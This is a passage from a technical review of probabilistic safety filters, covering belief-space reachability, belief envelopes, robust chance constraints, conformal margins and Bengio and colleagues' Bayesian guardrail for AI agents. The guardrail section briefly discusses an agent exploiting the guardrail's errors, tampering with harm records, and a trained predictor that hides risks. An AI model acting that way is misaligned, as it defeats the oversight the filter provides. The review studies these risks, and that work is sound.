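Here x is the physical state, b is the belief, and g(x) is the margin before the car collides or leaves the road. As in other reachability games, the car chooses the safest control u and the person chooses the most harmful movement v. But here their choices determine the next belief b′ as well as the next physical state x′, so the calculation accounts for what the car will learn from the person's next moves and how the person could move to keep it from learning.

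To avoid excessive caution, the filter ignores hypotheses with a low probability. If the probability of "Segway" falls below 20%, the filter no longer guards against movements that only a Segway rider could make. It then allows for 2 m of movement across the road over the next second, instead of 8 m. The filter keeps the hypothesis and considers it again if its probability rises back above 20%. The reachability calculation accounts for the possibility of such a rise.

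The safety proof assumes that, at every moment, at least one hypothesis the filter still considers allows the person's next movement. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. It is much weaker than requiring a correct belief. A car that gives "Segway" a probability of 25% when the evidence supports 90% is still protected. The proof fails if the person makes a fast movement after that probability has dropped below 20%. If the inference hypothesis holds and the value function is exact, the car is safe against any opponent, however deceptive.

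### What the opponent learned

Exact calculation is impossible with 18 variables, so Hu and colleagues trained one neural network to keep the car safe and another to make the opponent cause failures. In one simulation, the opponent hid its type for more than four seconds by alternating between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider. The car then steered left. The opponent followed in a direction that a Segway cannot take, which revealed that it was on foot, and the car passed safely on the other side.

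*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) shows an opponent using the same strategy, keeping the car's belief close to 50% for each type. The car takes longer to rule out one type, so it has to prepare for both kinds of movement while it gets closer. The strategy does not by itself break the inference hypothesis, because both types stay above the 20% threshold.

In 1,000 simulated encounters, the car stayed safe in 94.3% with the belief-space filter and 77.7% with a filter that uses only the physical state and always guards against every type. Hu also reports completion rates of 99.8% and 37.6%, respectively, but these seem to exclude only runs that exceeded the ten-second limit. With failures excluded too, the 2023 paper's figures imply that the car got through safely in 94.1% and 15.4% of runs.

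The corresponding failure rates in the 2023 paper, 5.7% and 22.3%, come from runs in which the simulator forced the opponent to satisfy the inference hypothesis. Hu and colleagues also tested three other opponents. The table shows how often the car collided or left the road in 1,000 runs, and includes a filter that relies on the most probable hypothesis.

| Opponent | Belief-space filter | Filter without beliefs | Filter that trusts the most probable hypothesis |
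|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, must obey the inference hypothesis | 5.7% | 22.3% | 40.7% |
| Deceptive, free to break it | 36.4% | 8.1% | 62.5% |
| Hostile, but trained without beliefs | 1.0% | 7.4% | 5.2% |
| Walking to a destination, somewhat erratically | 0.5% | 5.2% | 10.3% |

When the opponent could violate the hypothesis, the belief-space filter failed more than four times as often as the filter without beliefs. But the filter without beliefs gave up much of its usefulness for that safety, since the car failed to get through safely and on time in 84.4% of those runs. Against the more ordinary walker, the belief-space filter was safer and far more useful.

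Hu and colleagues also tested a smaller version with five variables, where they could replace the neural networks with an accurate grid calculation. While the inference hypothesis held, neither filter failed in 1,000 runs, and the belief-space filter got the car through in 4.7 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 seconds for the other filter. When the opponent could also act on types with a probability as low as 5%, the belief-space filter failed in 3.3% of runs, while the other filter still never failed. Using beliefs therefore saved time here but did not improve safety. The 22.3% failure rate in the larger test may partly reflect how hard it is to train a filter that has to guard against everything.

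The belief-space filter can sometimes recover from a broken assumption. In one run, the car started with a 92% belief that the person would not cross, and the person later reversed direction in a way the filter had ruled out. The car updated its belief fast enough to pass safely, while two alternatives that relied more on the most likely hypotheses collided. This was a single scenario, so the 36.4% failure rate is better evidence of how well the filter handles such opponents.

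The method also works with learned predictions. In another test, a neural network trained on real traffic predicted 64 possible paths for an oncoming car. An opponent trained against the system made small changes to its driving that caused large shifts in these predictions, and used them to intercept the other car. Hu and colleagues tested this at only one intersection.

### Certifying the filter where inference is reliable

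Hu next asks what a designer can guarantee when both the neural networks and the inference make mistakes. The direct approach is to simulate many encounters and count the failures. Each encounter starts from a random combination of positions and beliefs that the filter considers safe. If k of N runs fail, the certified failure rate is the smallest ε for which

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summing over i from 0 to k

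The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. Hu sets β to 0.00001, so there is at most one chance in 100,000 that the procedure certifies a failure rate that is too low. Of 20,000 runs of up to ten seconds, 438 failed, so the observed safety rate was 97.8%. The certified safety rate was 97.34%.

Most of the failures occurred in the few runs where the inference hypothesis broke.

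| Inference during the run | Runs | Unsafe runs | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 475 | 338 | 71% |
| Held | 19,525 | 100 | 0.5% |

A designer could make the whole filter stricter by demanding a larger safety margin at the start. Raising the margin from 0.1 to 0.7 on the value function's scale increased the certified rate to only 98.7% and excluded many situations that the car could have handled.

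Hu instead trains a separate classifier on a million simulated encounters to predict, from the starting positions and beliefs, whether inference will hold throughout the encounter. The starting states that pass both this check and the filter's own check form the trusted inference region. Of 20,000 new runs from this region, 107 failed, which gives a certified safety rate of 99.21%. In a separate test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting states and misclassified 0.92%.

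Inference had failed in 101 of the 107 unsafe runs, so the classifier still missed some of the cases it was trained to find. The other six had correct inference, down from 100 before. By avoiding starts with unreliable inference, the classifier apparently also avoided most of the starts where the neural filter itself was weak. The 71% in the table therefore probably overstates the harm that failed inference caused on its own, because some starting positions are difficult for both parts of the system.

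The certificate does not cover rejected encounters. The car checks once, at the start, whether the encounter falls inside the region. If it doesn't, the car must hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. If that fallback failed in a fifth of the rejected encounters, it would add about 0.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than the certified limit of 0.79% inside the region.

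### Why the certificate covers only the tested opponent

All the verification runs used one fixed opponent policy, so the 99.21% applies only to encounters with that opponent and with starting states chosen the same way. Hu states this limit and adds that the guarantee may fail if the car's actions change how people behave. The argument for testing against a hostile opponent is that less aggressive people should usually cause fewer failures.

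The 2023 results support this for ordinary walkers, against whom the belief-space filter failed in 0.5% of runs. They do not support it for other hostile opponents, since removing one restriction raised the failure rate from 5.7% to 36.4%. Training does not reliably find the worst opponent. The filter without beliefs failed in 7.4% of runs against the opponent trained against it, but in 22.3% against an opponent trained against the belief-space filter.

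An opponent that adapts after certification can search for the filter's mistakes, as the planner with 1,000 manoeuvres does. It can try new movements and choose when to step into the road. A failure rate of 0.79%, averaged over random starting states, gives little protection against an opponent that can keep returning to the states where the filter fails.

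## Does checking a whole set of beliefs restore the guarantee?

A filter can guard against errors in its belief model by using a set of models and allowing an action only if it is safe under every belief those models produce. If the set contains the true model, the risk limit again bounds the actual risk of harm, not only the computed risk. The designer needs a good reason to think the true model is in the set, and a larger set blocks more actions.

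### From test results to a range of error rates

Scarbro and Mangal build such a set for agents whose camera and neural network sometimes misread the scene. They assume that the designer knows the dynamics exactly and is unsure only about the observation probabilities. The designer tests the sensor in every true state and counts how often each reading occurs. A Clopper–Pearson interval turns each count into a range of probabilities. If the sensor makes k errors in n tests, with k between 1 and n − 1, the ends of the range satisfy

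Pr(k or more errors | p⁻) = α/2 and Pr(k or fewer errors | p⁺) = α/2

The interval misses the true error rate with probability at most α, however few tests there are. All the intervals have to be right at once, so the designer adds their values of α to bound the chance that any is wrong.

Suppose the designer tests the sensor on 80 clear and 80 blocked crossings and counts 8 errors in each group. To have 95% confidence in both error-rate intervals together, the designer can give each an α of 2.5%, and both then run from about 4% to about 20%. Twenty tests with no errors would give almost the same upper limit, so a designer who uses these intervals won't conclude from a short lucky run that the sensor is perfect.

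The filter now has to use the worst error rates in the range. A blocked crossing could give a "clear" reading 20% of the time and a clear crossing only 80% of the time, so each "clear" reading divides the odds of "blocked" by four instead of nine.

| "Clear" readings in a row | Belief in "blocked" if the error rate is 10% | Highest belief in "blocked" if error rates can be up to 20% |
|---|---|---|
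| 2 | 1/82 (1.2%) | 1/17 (5.9%) |
| 3 | 1/730 (0.14%) | 1/65 (1.5%) |
| 4 | 1/6,562 (0.015%) | 1/257 (0.39%) |

Under a 1% limit, the robot waits for a fourth "clear" reading. If the sensor is right only 80% of the time, this extra reading keeps the real risk within the limit, whereas the filter with a single belief exceeded it. If the sensor is right 90% of the time, the extra reading is unnecessary. More tests reduce this unnecessary waiting. With 80 errors in 800 tests of each kind, the upper limit on the error rate falls to about 13%, and three readings are enough again.

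Larger models need more data because more intervals have to be right at once. TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 possible readings, so it needs 256 intervals. For 95% confidence in all of them, the chance α that any given interval is wrong can be only about 0.02%. A reading that never occurred in 100 tests could then have a probability of up to 8.8%, compared with 3.6% if only one interval had to be right.

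### The belief envelope

Each model in the set gives a different belief after the same readings. A belief envelope is a set that contains all these beliefs. Scarbro and Mangal start from a shield that assumes perfect perception, as in their single-belief method. For each action and across all beliefs in the envelope, they find the lowest probability that this shield would allow the action in the true state. Their filter permits the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

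They work through an example with two states that never change. The belief in state 1 is currently between 0.4 and 0.6. The next reading has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The new belief in state 1 is lowest when the old belief and the reading's probability in state 1 are as low as possible and its probability in state 2 is as high as possible:

0.4 × 0.7 ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.54

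The opposite choices give 27/31, or about 0.87. Suppose an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 0.6. A filter using the middle of each range would compute a belief of 0.73 and allow the action, but the envelope filter would block it.

With more states and readings, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store. The prediction step is linear, so it keeps a convex set convex (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). But Bayes' rule multiplies uncertain beliefs by uncertain observation probabilities and divides by the sum of the products, so the resulting set may not be convex. Each corner of the old set can also produce many new ones, so the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

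Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a simpler, larger set with linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a linear formula under linear constraints. Each update has four steps:

1. The filter applies the known transition probabilities to every belief in the envelope.
2. It replaces each product of a predicted belief and an observation probability with four linear inequalities that the true product always satisfies. If the two factors lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.7 and 0.9, for example, the inequalities allow 0.5 × 0.8 to be anything from 0.39 to 0.41.
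3. It rescales the variables so that the division in Bayes' rule disappears. This does not change the answer.
4. For each state, it solves one linear program for the highest possible belief and another for the lowest.

The new envelope is the set of beliefs within these upper and lower limits. It contains every belief that the set of models can produce, and some that none of them can. These extra beliefs can make the filter block an acceptable action but cannot make it permit an unacceptable one. The method also lets the observation probabilities change within their ranges at every step, even though a real sensor's error rates may be constant. This enlarges the envelope further, but it means the filter doesn't have to reprocess the whole history after each reading.

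To measure the effect, Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a large sample of possible beliefs in 200 TaxiNet runs. The envelope's lowest safety probability for an action was on average 4.8 percentage points below the sample's lowest. Part of this gap may not be error, because the sample can miss the worst belief. Even so, an error of that size could exceed a 1% risk limit several times over. Their experiments used safety thresholds from 50% to 95%, which allow much more than 1% risk per step.

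### A guarantee with two probabilities

The resulting theorem has one probability inside another. With probability at least λ over the test data, the designer gets a shield for which

Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)^H

Here γ is the lowest probability that an action permitted in the true state keeps the system inside the safe set. It was 1 in all four benchmarks. The confidence λ accounts for the chance that unrepresentative test data produced an interval that doesn't contain the true value. The theorem also requires the system to start in the safe set and always have at least one permitted action.

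The bound falls quickly because the shield allows a risk of up to 1 − β at every step. For β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound guarantees only a 36% probability of staying safe for 20 steps. A 99% guarantee over the same period would require a β of about 0.9995.

The envelope shield was safer than its bound guaranteed. With β = 0.95, it avoided failure in 66% of ordinary TaxiNet runs, compared with the guaranteed 36%. In Obstacle, which has 25 steps, it avoided failure in 94% of runs, compared with 28%.

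### Results on four benchmarks

TaxiNet is the aircraft-taxiing problem. In Obstacle, a robot crosses a 7 × 7 grid with 50 states but only three possible sensor readings. CartPole requires balancing a pole on a moving cart. In Refuel, a robot must avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, and it can't sense either danger directly. TaxiNet used error data from a real taxiing vision system, while Obstacle and Refuel used invented sensor errors.

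Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields. The first used the envelope, the second 500 sampled beliefs, the third a single belief, and the fourth only the latest reading. The fifth was the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues, which ignores probabilities. A learned controller proposed actions, and when the shield blocked one, a random permitted action replaced it.

In ordinary runs, the simulator drew the observation probabilities at random from their ranges. For the worst-case runs, the researchers searched those ranges for fixed probabilities that caused as many failures as possible. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, with 200 runs per entry. Each shield that has a threshold uses the threshold that led to the fewest failures.

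| Benchmark and shield | Ordinary: failed / stuck | Worst case: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, envelope | 25.5% / 21.5% | 27% / 34.5% |
| TaxiNet, sampled beliefs | 26.5% / 26.5% | 34.5% / 22% |
| TaxiNet, single belief | 35.5% / 15.5% | 37.5% / 14% |
| TaxiNet, latest reading | 8.5% / 91.5% | 8.5% / 91.5% |
| TaxiNet, support | 9% / 91% | 3.5% / 96.5% |
| Obstacle, envelope | 5.5% / 80.5% | 7.5% / 78.5% |
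| Obstacle, sampled beliefs | 8.5% / 86% | 8.5% / 79% |
| Obstacle, single belief | 16% / 52.5% | 12% / 56.5% |
| Obstacle, latest reading | 1% / 99% | 2% / 98% |
| Obstacle, support | 1% / 99% | 2% / 98% |
| CartPole, envelope | too costly | too costly |
| CartPole, sampled beliefs | 0.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |
| CartPole, single belief | 1.5% / 0% | 3% / 0% |
| CartPole, latest reading | 1.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |
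| CartPole, support | 1.5% / 0% | 1.5% / 0% |
| Refuel, envelope | too costly | too costly |
| Refuel, sampled beliefs | 0% / 100% | 0% / 89% |
| Refuel, single belief | 0% / 84% | 0% / 58.5% |
| Refuel, latest reading | 0% / 97.5% | 0.5% / 94.5% |
| Refuel, support | too costly | too costly |

On TaxiNet and Obstacle, the envelope led to fewer failures than a single belief, but more runs got stuck. The support-based shield has no winning region on TaxiNet, so it blocked almost every run from the start. On CartPole, one reading nearly identifies the state, and the choice of shield hardly mattered.

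The envelope's advantage on TaxiNet is less certain than it appears in the table. When Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals in another worst-case test, the best envelope setting failed in 27% of runs and got stuck in 19.5%. The best single-belief setting failed in 29.5% but got stuck in only 0.5%. As a result, many more of its runs ended safely.

Choosing thresholds to minimise failures also favours caution. On Refuel, a shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of ordinary runs safely at a threshold of 50%. The other 3% failed, and none got stuck. No other shield there completed more than 62%.

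The worst-case search was small. For most benchmarks, it tried 100 sets of probabilities and tested each in only five runs. Where possible, the researchers searched for the worst case for the envelope shield, then reused the result for the other shields. This may be why, on Obstacle, the single-belief shield failed less often in the "worst case" than in ordinary runs.

Updating and checking the envelope took 83 milliseconds on TaxiNet, about 9,000 times as long as with a single belief. The method was too slow for CartPole's 82 states and Refuel's 344. Sampling beliefs took 21 milliseconds on TaxiNet and also worked on the larger problems, but it has no safety proof because the sample can miss the most dangerous belief.

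### Repeated errors are still outside the set

Suppose glare again makes the sensor at the crossing repeat its first reading. After four "clear" readings, the true probability of "blocked" is still 10%, but the highest probability in the envelope is 0.39%, so the robot crosses at ten times its risk limit.

Tests might not reveal the problem. If the designer takes one reading at each test crossing, the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, and the interval contains that rate. The envelope contains many possible error rates, but in every model the errors are independent given the state. Letting the rates change at each step does not help. After a false "clear" at a blocked crossing, glare makes the next reading "clear" with certainty, so the error rate for that reading is 100%, while the interval ends at 20%.

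If the designer extended the range to 100%, "clear" readings would no longer count as evidence and the robot would never cross. Adding glare to the model as a hidden condition works better, but the designer must also choose a range for how often glare occurs. If that range reaches 10%, the robot again never crosses, however many "clear" readings it gets in a row.

### Sets of distributions for continuous quantities

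For positions and speeds, designers can replace the single bell curve with a set of probability distributions, called an ambiguity set. A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the probability of harm to stay within the limit for every distribution in the set. The required margin depends heavily on how the designer describes the possible errors, as the table shows for a robot near a flat wall with a 1% limit and a computed standard deviation of 9 cm.

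| Distributions that the filter must allow for | Margin in standard deviations | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Only the computed bell curve | 2.33 | 21 cm |
| Bell curves with up to twice the computed spread | 4.65 | 42 cm |
| Any distribution with the computed mean and spread | 9.95 | 90 cm |
| Any distribution as far from the computed one, in relative entropy, as a bell curve with twice the spread | 12.9 | 116 cm |

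The margin of 9.95 standard deviations comes from Chebyshev's one-sided inequality. It holds even if the distribution has unusually heavy tails, but only if the mean and standard deviation are correct. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) points out that an earlier planner of this kind assumed that the designer knew both. *Efficient Probabilistic Planning with Maximum-Coverage Distributionally Robust Backward Reachable Trees* (2025) uses sets of distributions in which the mean and covariance can be uncertain too.

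The relative-entropy set contains distributions of any shape, up to a chosen distance R from a reference bell curve. Wolf and McMahon (2026), in *Relative Entropy-Bounded Ambiguous Chance Constraints for Robust Planning in Nonlinear Systems*, bound the true risk when the reference gives a risk of p. In a slightly rearranged form, their bound is

true risk ≤ [ln(1 + (eᵗ − 1)p) + R] ÷ t

The bound holds for every positive t, so the designer can choose the t that makes it lowest. For a computed risk of 1%, the lowest bound is 2.7% if R is 0.01 and 8.1% if R is 0.1.

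R is difficult to choose. Wolf and McMahon use the error of the linear approximation to derive a limit on how fast R can grow, and apply it to spacecraft guidance. Their calculation requires a maximum for the squared approximation error, but in general no maximum exists, so they use a multiple of the average instead. They also assume that the designer knows the true nonlinear dynamics. Their set therefore covers errors from simplifying a correct model, but not errors in the model itself.

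Wasserstein sets are based on a distance that depends on how much probability has to move and how far. If the allowed average movement is 1 mm, 1% of the probability can move 10 cm, so a 1% limit requires nearly all the probability to be more than 10 cm from the wall. To find the worst case for a distribution made of separate points, *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) sorts the points by their distance from the target region and moves the nearest ones there until the allowed movement runs out.

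The size of a Wasserstein set can be learned from data. *Learn-To-Propagate* learns it from independent samples, with a stated confidence. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* learns a set that covers the state's distribution at all future times and shrinks as the number of samples grows. Both approaches need representative data, and repeated samples taken under the same glare add little information.

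Other methods consider every distribution within a given radius of a reference distribution. *U-OBCA* (2026) converts the worst-case collision-avoidance constraint over this set into an ordinary condition that a planner can check. *Residual-Aware Distributionally Robust EKF* (2026) builds the set into the estimator, an extended Kalman filter, to allow for linearisation errors as well as wrong noise models. These methods can still be overconfident if the radius is too small.

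The H-infinity filter on Paudel and Borquez's quadrotor doesn't assume noise probabilities. The designer supplies weights for the disturbances and sensor errors, along with a parameter γ that controls how conservative the filter is. For the quadrotor's position, setting γ² to twice the sensor-error weight would raise the long-run computed variance by 41%.

For a nonlinear system, Paudel and Borquez's guarantee holds only if the filter's upper bound on the covariance also holds for the true system. It still requires zero-mean Gaussian errors, so it does not cover a constant sensor offset.

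### The most cautious plausible theory

A set can also contain completely different explanations of the data, such as "the sensor's errors are independent" and "the sensor repeats its first reading". *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such a set in guardrails, which are safety filters that reject an AI agent's action if it is too likely to cause harm. Each explanation, called a theory, assigns probabilities to observations and to harm, and Bayes' rule updates the probability of each theory as data come in.

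Averaging the theories' harm estimates gives the usual Bayesian risk. But if the true theory has a low probability, the average can be low even when that theory predicts harm. Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest estimate among the theories that are still plausible. They rank the theories from most to least probable and count a theory as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.

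Their main theorem for changing, dependent data says that if α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true risk of harm ≤ highest risk among the remaining theories

at every time and for every action. The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's probability does not increase on average. The true theory's probability therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. As long as it stays above that level, the true theory remains on the list, and the highest estimate cannot be lower than the true risk.

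This rule can handle glare at the crossing. Suppose δ is 5% and the theory that the sensor repeats its first reading starts with a probability of 1%. Then α has to be below 0.0005. After any unbroken run of "clear" readings, this theory stays on the list and gives a 10% risk, so the robot waits. A "blocked" reading after a "clear" one rules the theory out, and the robot can then cross once "clear" readings outnumber "blocked" ones by three.

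The rule gets very cautious when there are many theories. If a million theories start out equally likely and δ is 1%, α must be below one in 100 million. The guardrail then has to consider extremely improbable theories, and one of them may predict harm from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues also prove that, given enough independent observations from a fixed source, the true risk is at most the risk under the theory whose probability times predicted harm is highest. This bound doesn't require choosing α, but the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed.

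Both results require the true theory to be on the original list with a probability above zero. If the crossing has a low cable and no theory includes cables, the bound does not apply. When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the probability moves to the theories that predict the observations best, but these can still be wrong about harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum post, accepts the theorems but questions whether anyone can enforce their assumptions without already assuming the safety that the theorems are meant to establish.

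### A test with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions with random rewards. The average rewards depend on a hidden list of ten zeros and ones, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the run, so the agent has to look for high rewards while avoiding the highest ones. They simulated 10,000 runs of up to 25 steps for each setting.

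With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged over all the theories, and neither was consistently better. Even a guardrail given the true theory did not prevent explosions when the limit was a 10% risk per action, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

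The highest estimate was at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but many of the actions counted were harmless. With a large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The true theory was always on the list, so the experiment could not test the most important assumption, which is that the list includes the true theory.

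Real guardrails would also need to approximate the probabilities, since the list of theories would be too long to check. Bengio and colleagues suggest using neural networks for this, but warn that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. The theories "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" are also indistinguishable until the recording fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the record as harm, the cautious rule can help prevent the first attempt, because both theories are still on the list.

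### Later versions of the proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a larger system, called Scientist AI, that could serve as such a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that an action causes harm and reject the action if the estimate crosses a threshold. The paper notes that conditional probabilities are undefined when a question's premise has zero probability, so the guardrail could also reject questions with very improbable premises.

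Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, that training might produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. They bound its probability by the product of two quantities. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts, and the other is how much training can increase that share. They argue that both are small if training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

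The paper's guarantee measures danger by the ideal Bayesian probabilities given the available data, not by the true probabilities. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, an honest predictor can underestimate it enough for the guardrail to let the action through. The paper treats whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as a separate question, which its theorems do not settle.

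## Can calibration data or checks during operation catch a wrong belief?

Calibration data and checks during operation can each catch some wrong beliefs. Before deployment, a designer can compare the belief with the true state in recorded test runs and add a margin for the errors found. This works for any kind of error, as long as the tests resemble the deployment. During operation, the controller can compare each measurement with the measurement it predicted. This check doesn't require the true state, but it misses errors that leave the measurements looking normal.

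### A margin from recorded errors

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a margin. Suppose a designer drives a robot past a wall in 19 test runs, tracks its true position with external cameras, and notes the largest error of the position estimate in each run. The margin should cover the error in a new run at least 90% of the time. The rule is to sort the n errors and take the one with rank

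k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the allowed miss rate. Here k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest error is 24 cm, the filter keeps the estimated position at least 24 cm from the wall.

The proof is a counting argument. If the new run is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it is among the lowest 18 with probability 18/20. The proof doesn't assume a bell curve or rely on the standard deviation that the estimator computes, so an overconfident estimator just gets a larger margin. Higher coverage requires more runs, at least 99 for 99%. The 90% is an average over the sets of test runs the designer might have collected. With 19 runs, about one designer in twenty would get a margin that covers less than 77% of new runs.

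The key assumption is that the test runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. Errors within a run can depend on each other without violating this assumption, because each run counts as one data point.

Calibration data can reveal the effect of glare at the crossing, which the belief envelope missed. Suppose the designer collects 50 test cases in which the sensor reported "clear" three times under the same glare as in deployment. On average, one in ten such crossings is blocked, so the chance of finding no blocked crossing among the 50 is 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a sensor without glare meets the 1% limit, the designer needs 299 cases with three "clear" readings and no blocked crossing. Only 36.5% of crossings give three "clear" readings, so this takes about 820 test crossings.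 Tests run only on cloudy days would not reveal the effect of glare.

Coverage is also an average over situations, so if only 2% of crossings are blocked, a method can reach 98% coverage and still miss every blocked crossing. Kim and colleagues avoided this in their experiment with the bottle of rice by calibrating only on runs that ended in a spill. Their threshold limits the share of spill-causing actions that the filter accepts, however rare spills are.

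### Installing the filter can make its data obsolete

A new filter changes how the robot behaves, so the old test runs may no longer be representative. For example, data on a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car don't show what the pedestrian will do when the car accelerates (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*). *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how calibration itself can make the data unrepresentative. The designer records how other agents behave around a controller without a margin, then adds the margin, and the other agents respond to the controller's new behaviour.

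The same can happen without other agents. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its filter may switch between the normal and safe controllers differently in deployment than in the calibration data.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian with a coverage target of 90%. When they calibrated only once, the pedestrian's path almost never stayed inside the predicted region. The simulated pedestrian steps away from the car, and the predictor doesn't model this reaction. The 90% guarantee therefore failed, although coverage near zero doesn't mean that the car hit the pedestrian.

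Their remedy is to recalibrate after each batch of runs and add an allowance for how others may react to the next change in the controls:

next radius ≥ measured radius + β × largest change in the controls

Here β limits how far the other agents' paths can shift for a given change in the robot's controls. The next controls depend on the next radius, so the method has to solve for both together. When the radius is shrinking, the next radius is (q + κr) ÷ (1 + κ), where q is the measured radius, r is the current radius and κ is the combined effect of a change in radius on the other agents' paths. In a second simulation, with small drones, r started at 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. After five updates, the radius was about 1 m.

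Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues kept coverage at the 90% target in the car simulation this way. The proof assumes that the first radius is already safe and that β is valid, which requires knowing how strongly people can react. The proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3, so it does not cover the drone test. That test also gives little evidence about the danger of ignoring reactions, because every method stayed collision-free and the other drones had themselves learned to avoid collisions.

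Prinster and colleagues avoid estimating this shift. They calibrate a limit on how far the new policy's action probabilities may depart from those of their known safe policy.

### A guarantee about the true state

Paudel and Borquez's reachability guarantee needed the estimator's covariance to be correct. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, replace that assumption with recorded errors. Their safety function combines a reachability calculation with a barrier condition, and they build it in four steps:

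1. They simulate many runs with the complete controller and filter, and record the largest estimation error in each run.
2. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius around the estimate. A bound on how fast the error can grow extends the radius to the moments between samples.
3. The filter counts an estimate as safe only if every state within the radius is safe, which in practice enlarges each obstacle.
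4. The reachability calculation treats corrections to the estimate as an opponent whose strength depends on the radius.

If the run starts safely and every action satisfies the barrier condition, the theorem guarantees that the true state stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

In the example, a vehicle must pass between round obstacles with a radius of 2.0, using noisy position measurements. With 500 calibration runs and a miss rate of 5%, the rule takes the 476th smallest error, which is 0.0742. Jahanshahi and Chen report that the vehicle stayed safe more often than the guaranteed 95%, but give no exact rate.

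The calibration runs used random disturbances, which largely cancel out over time. The stated limits would also allow a steady push of 0.1 in one direction. The estimator never corrects its velocity from the measurements, so after the full five seconds such a push would make the position estimate wrong by about 0.22, three times the calibrated radius. This does not contradict the theorem, because a run with a steady push is not exchangeable with runs under random disturbances. The guarantee therefore covers only disturbances that behave like those in the calibration runs, even though the reachability part of the method assumes the worst case.

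The bound on error growth between samples also looks too small. It allows the error to change by 0.0146 per second, but the disturbance limits alone allow 0.14 per second. The effect on the margin is minor because samples are only 0.02 seconds apart.

Changing the radius changes the filter, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the radius stabilises. In their example, the control input cancels out of the estimation error, so the filter's behaviour cannot affect the errors. The example therefore does not test the harder case where the filter does affect them. The method also needs the true state during calibration, which is easier to obtain in a laboratory with motion capture than on a public road.

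### Regions that adapt to moving people

Sheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, extend support-based shields to crowds. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next three steps, and the shield treats a region around each prediction as an obstacle. The last 30 prediction errors determine the size of the region. The method raises its target coverage slightly when a pedestrian falls outside the region and lowers it slightly otherwise.

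In the paper's worked example, the target miss rate is 5%, and the rule picks the largest of the 30 errors, which gives the region for the next step a radius of 0.736 grid cells. The adjustment after each miss is so small that the rule would pick a different rank only after about 24 misses in a row. Nearly all the adaptation therefore comes from replacing old errors with new ones.

The researchers replayed real pedestrian paths from three public datasets. The table shows how much of the time the robot kept at least half a cell away from everyone in the most crowded version of each scene, averaged over 100 runs.

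| Scene and number of pedestrians | No shield | Shield with predictions only | Shield with conformal regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH, 65 | 87.2% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Hotel, 55 | 92.1% | 95.7% | 98.2% |
| GC, 200 | 89.5% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

All the results in the last column meet the 95% target, but the target is an average over time, so the 5% of misses it allows could come when people are close. In the GC scene, the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged 0.25 cells, half the required distance, and a typical run broke the safety rule at some point. Avoiding the regions also nearly doubled the robot's travel time in that scene, from 39.6 to 74.3 seconds.

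The conformal regions cover errors about the pedestrians, whose current positions the robot observes exactly. The robot doesn't know its own position within a block of four cells, and Sheng and colleagues assume that its belief about this position is nearly perfect. The replayed pedestrians also cannot react to the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, among others, later addressed such reactions and criticised guarantees that hold only on average over time.

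### Conformal shielding on TaxiNet

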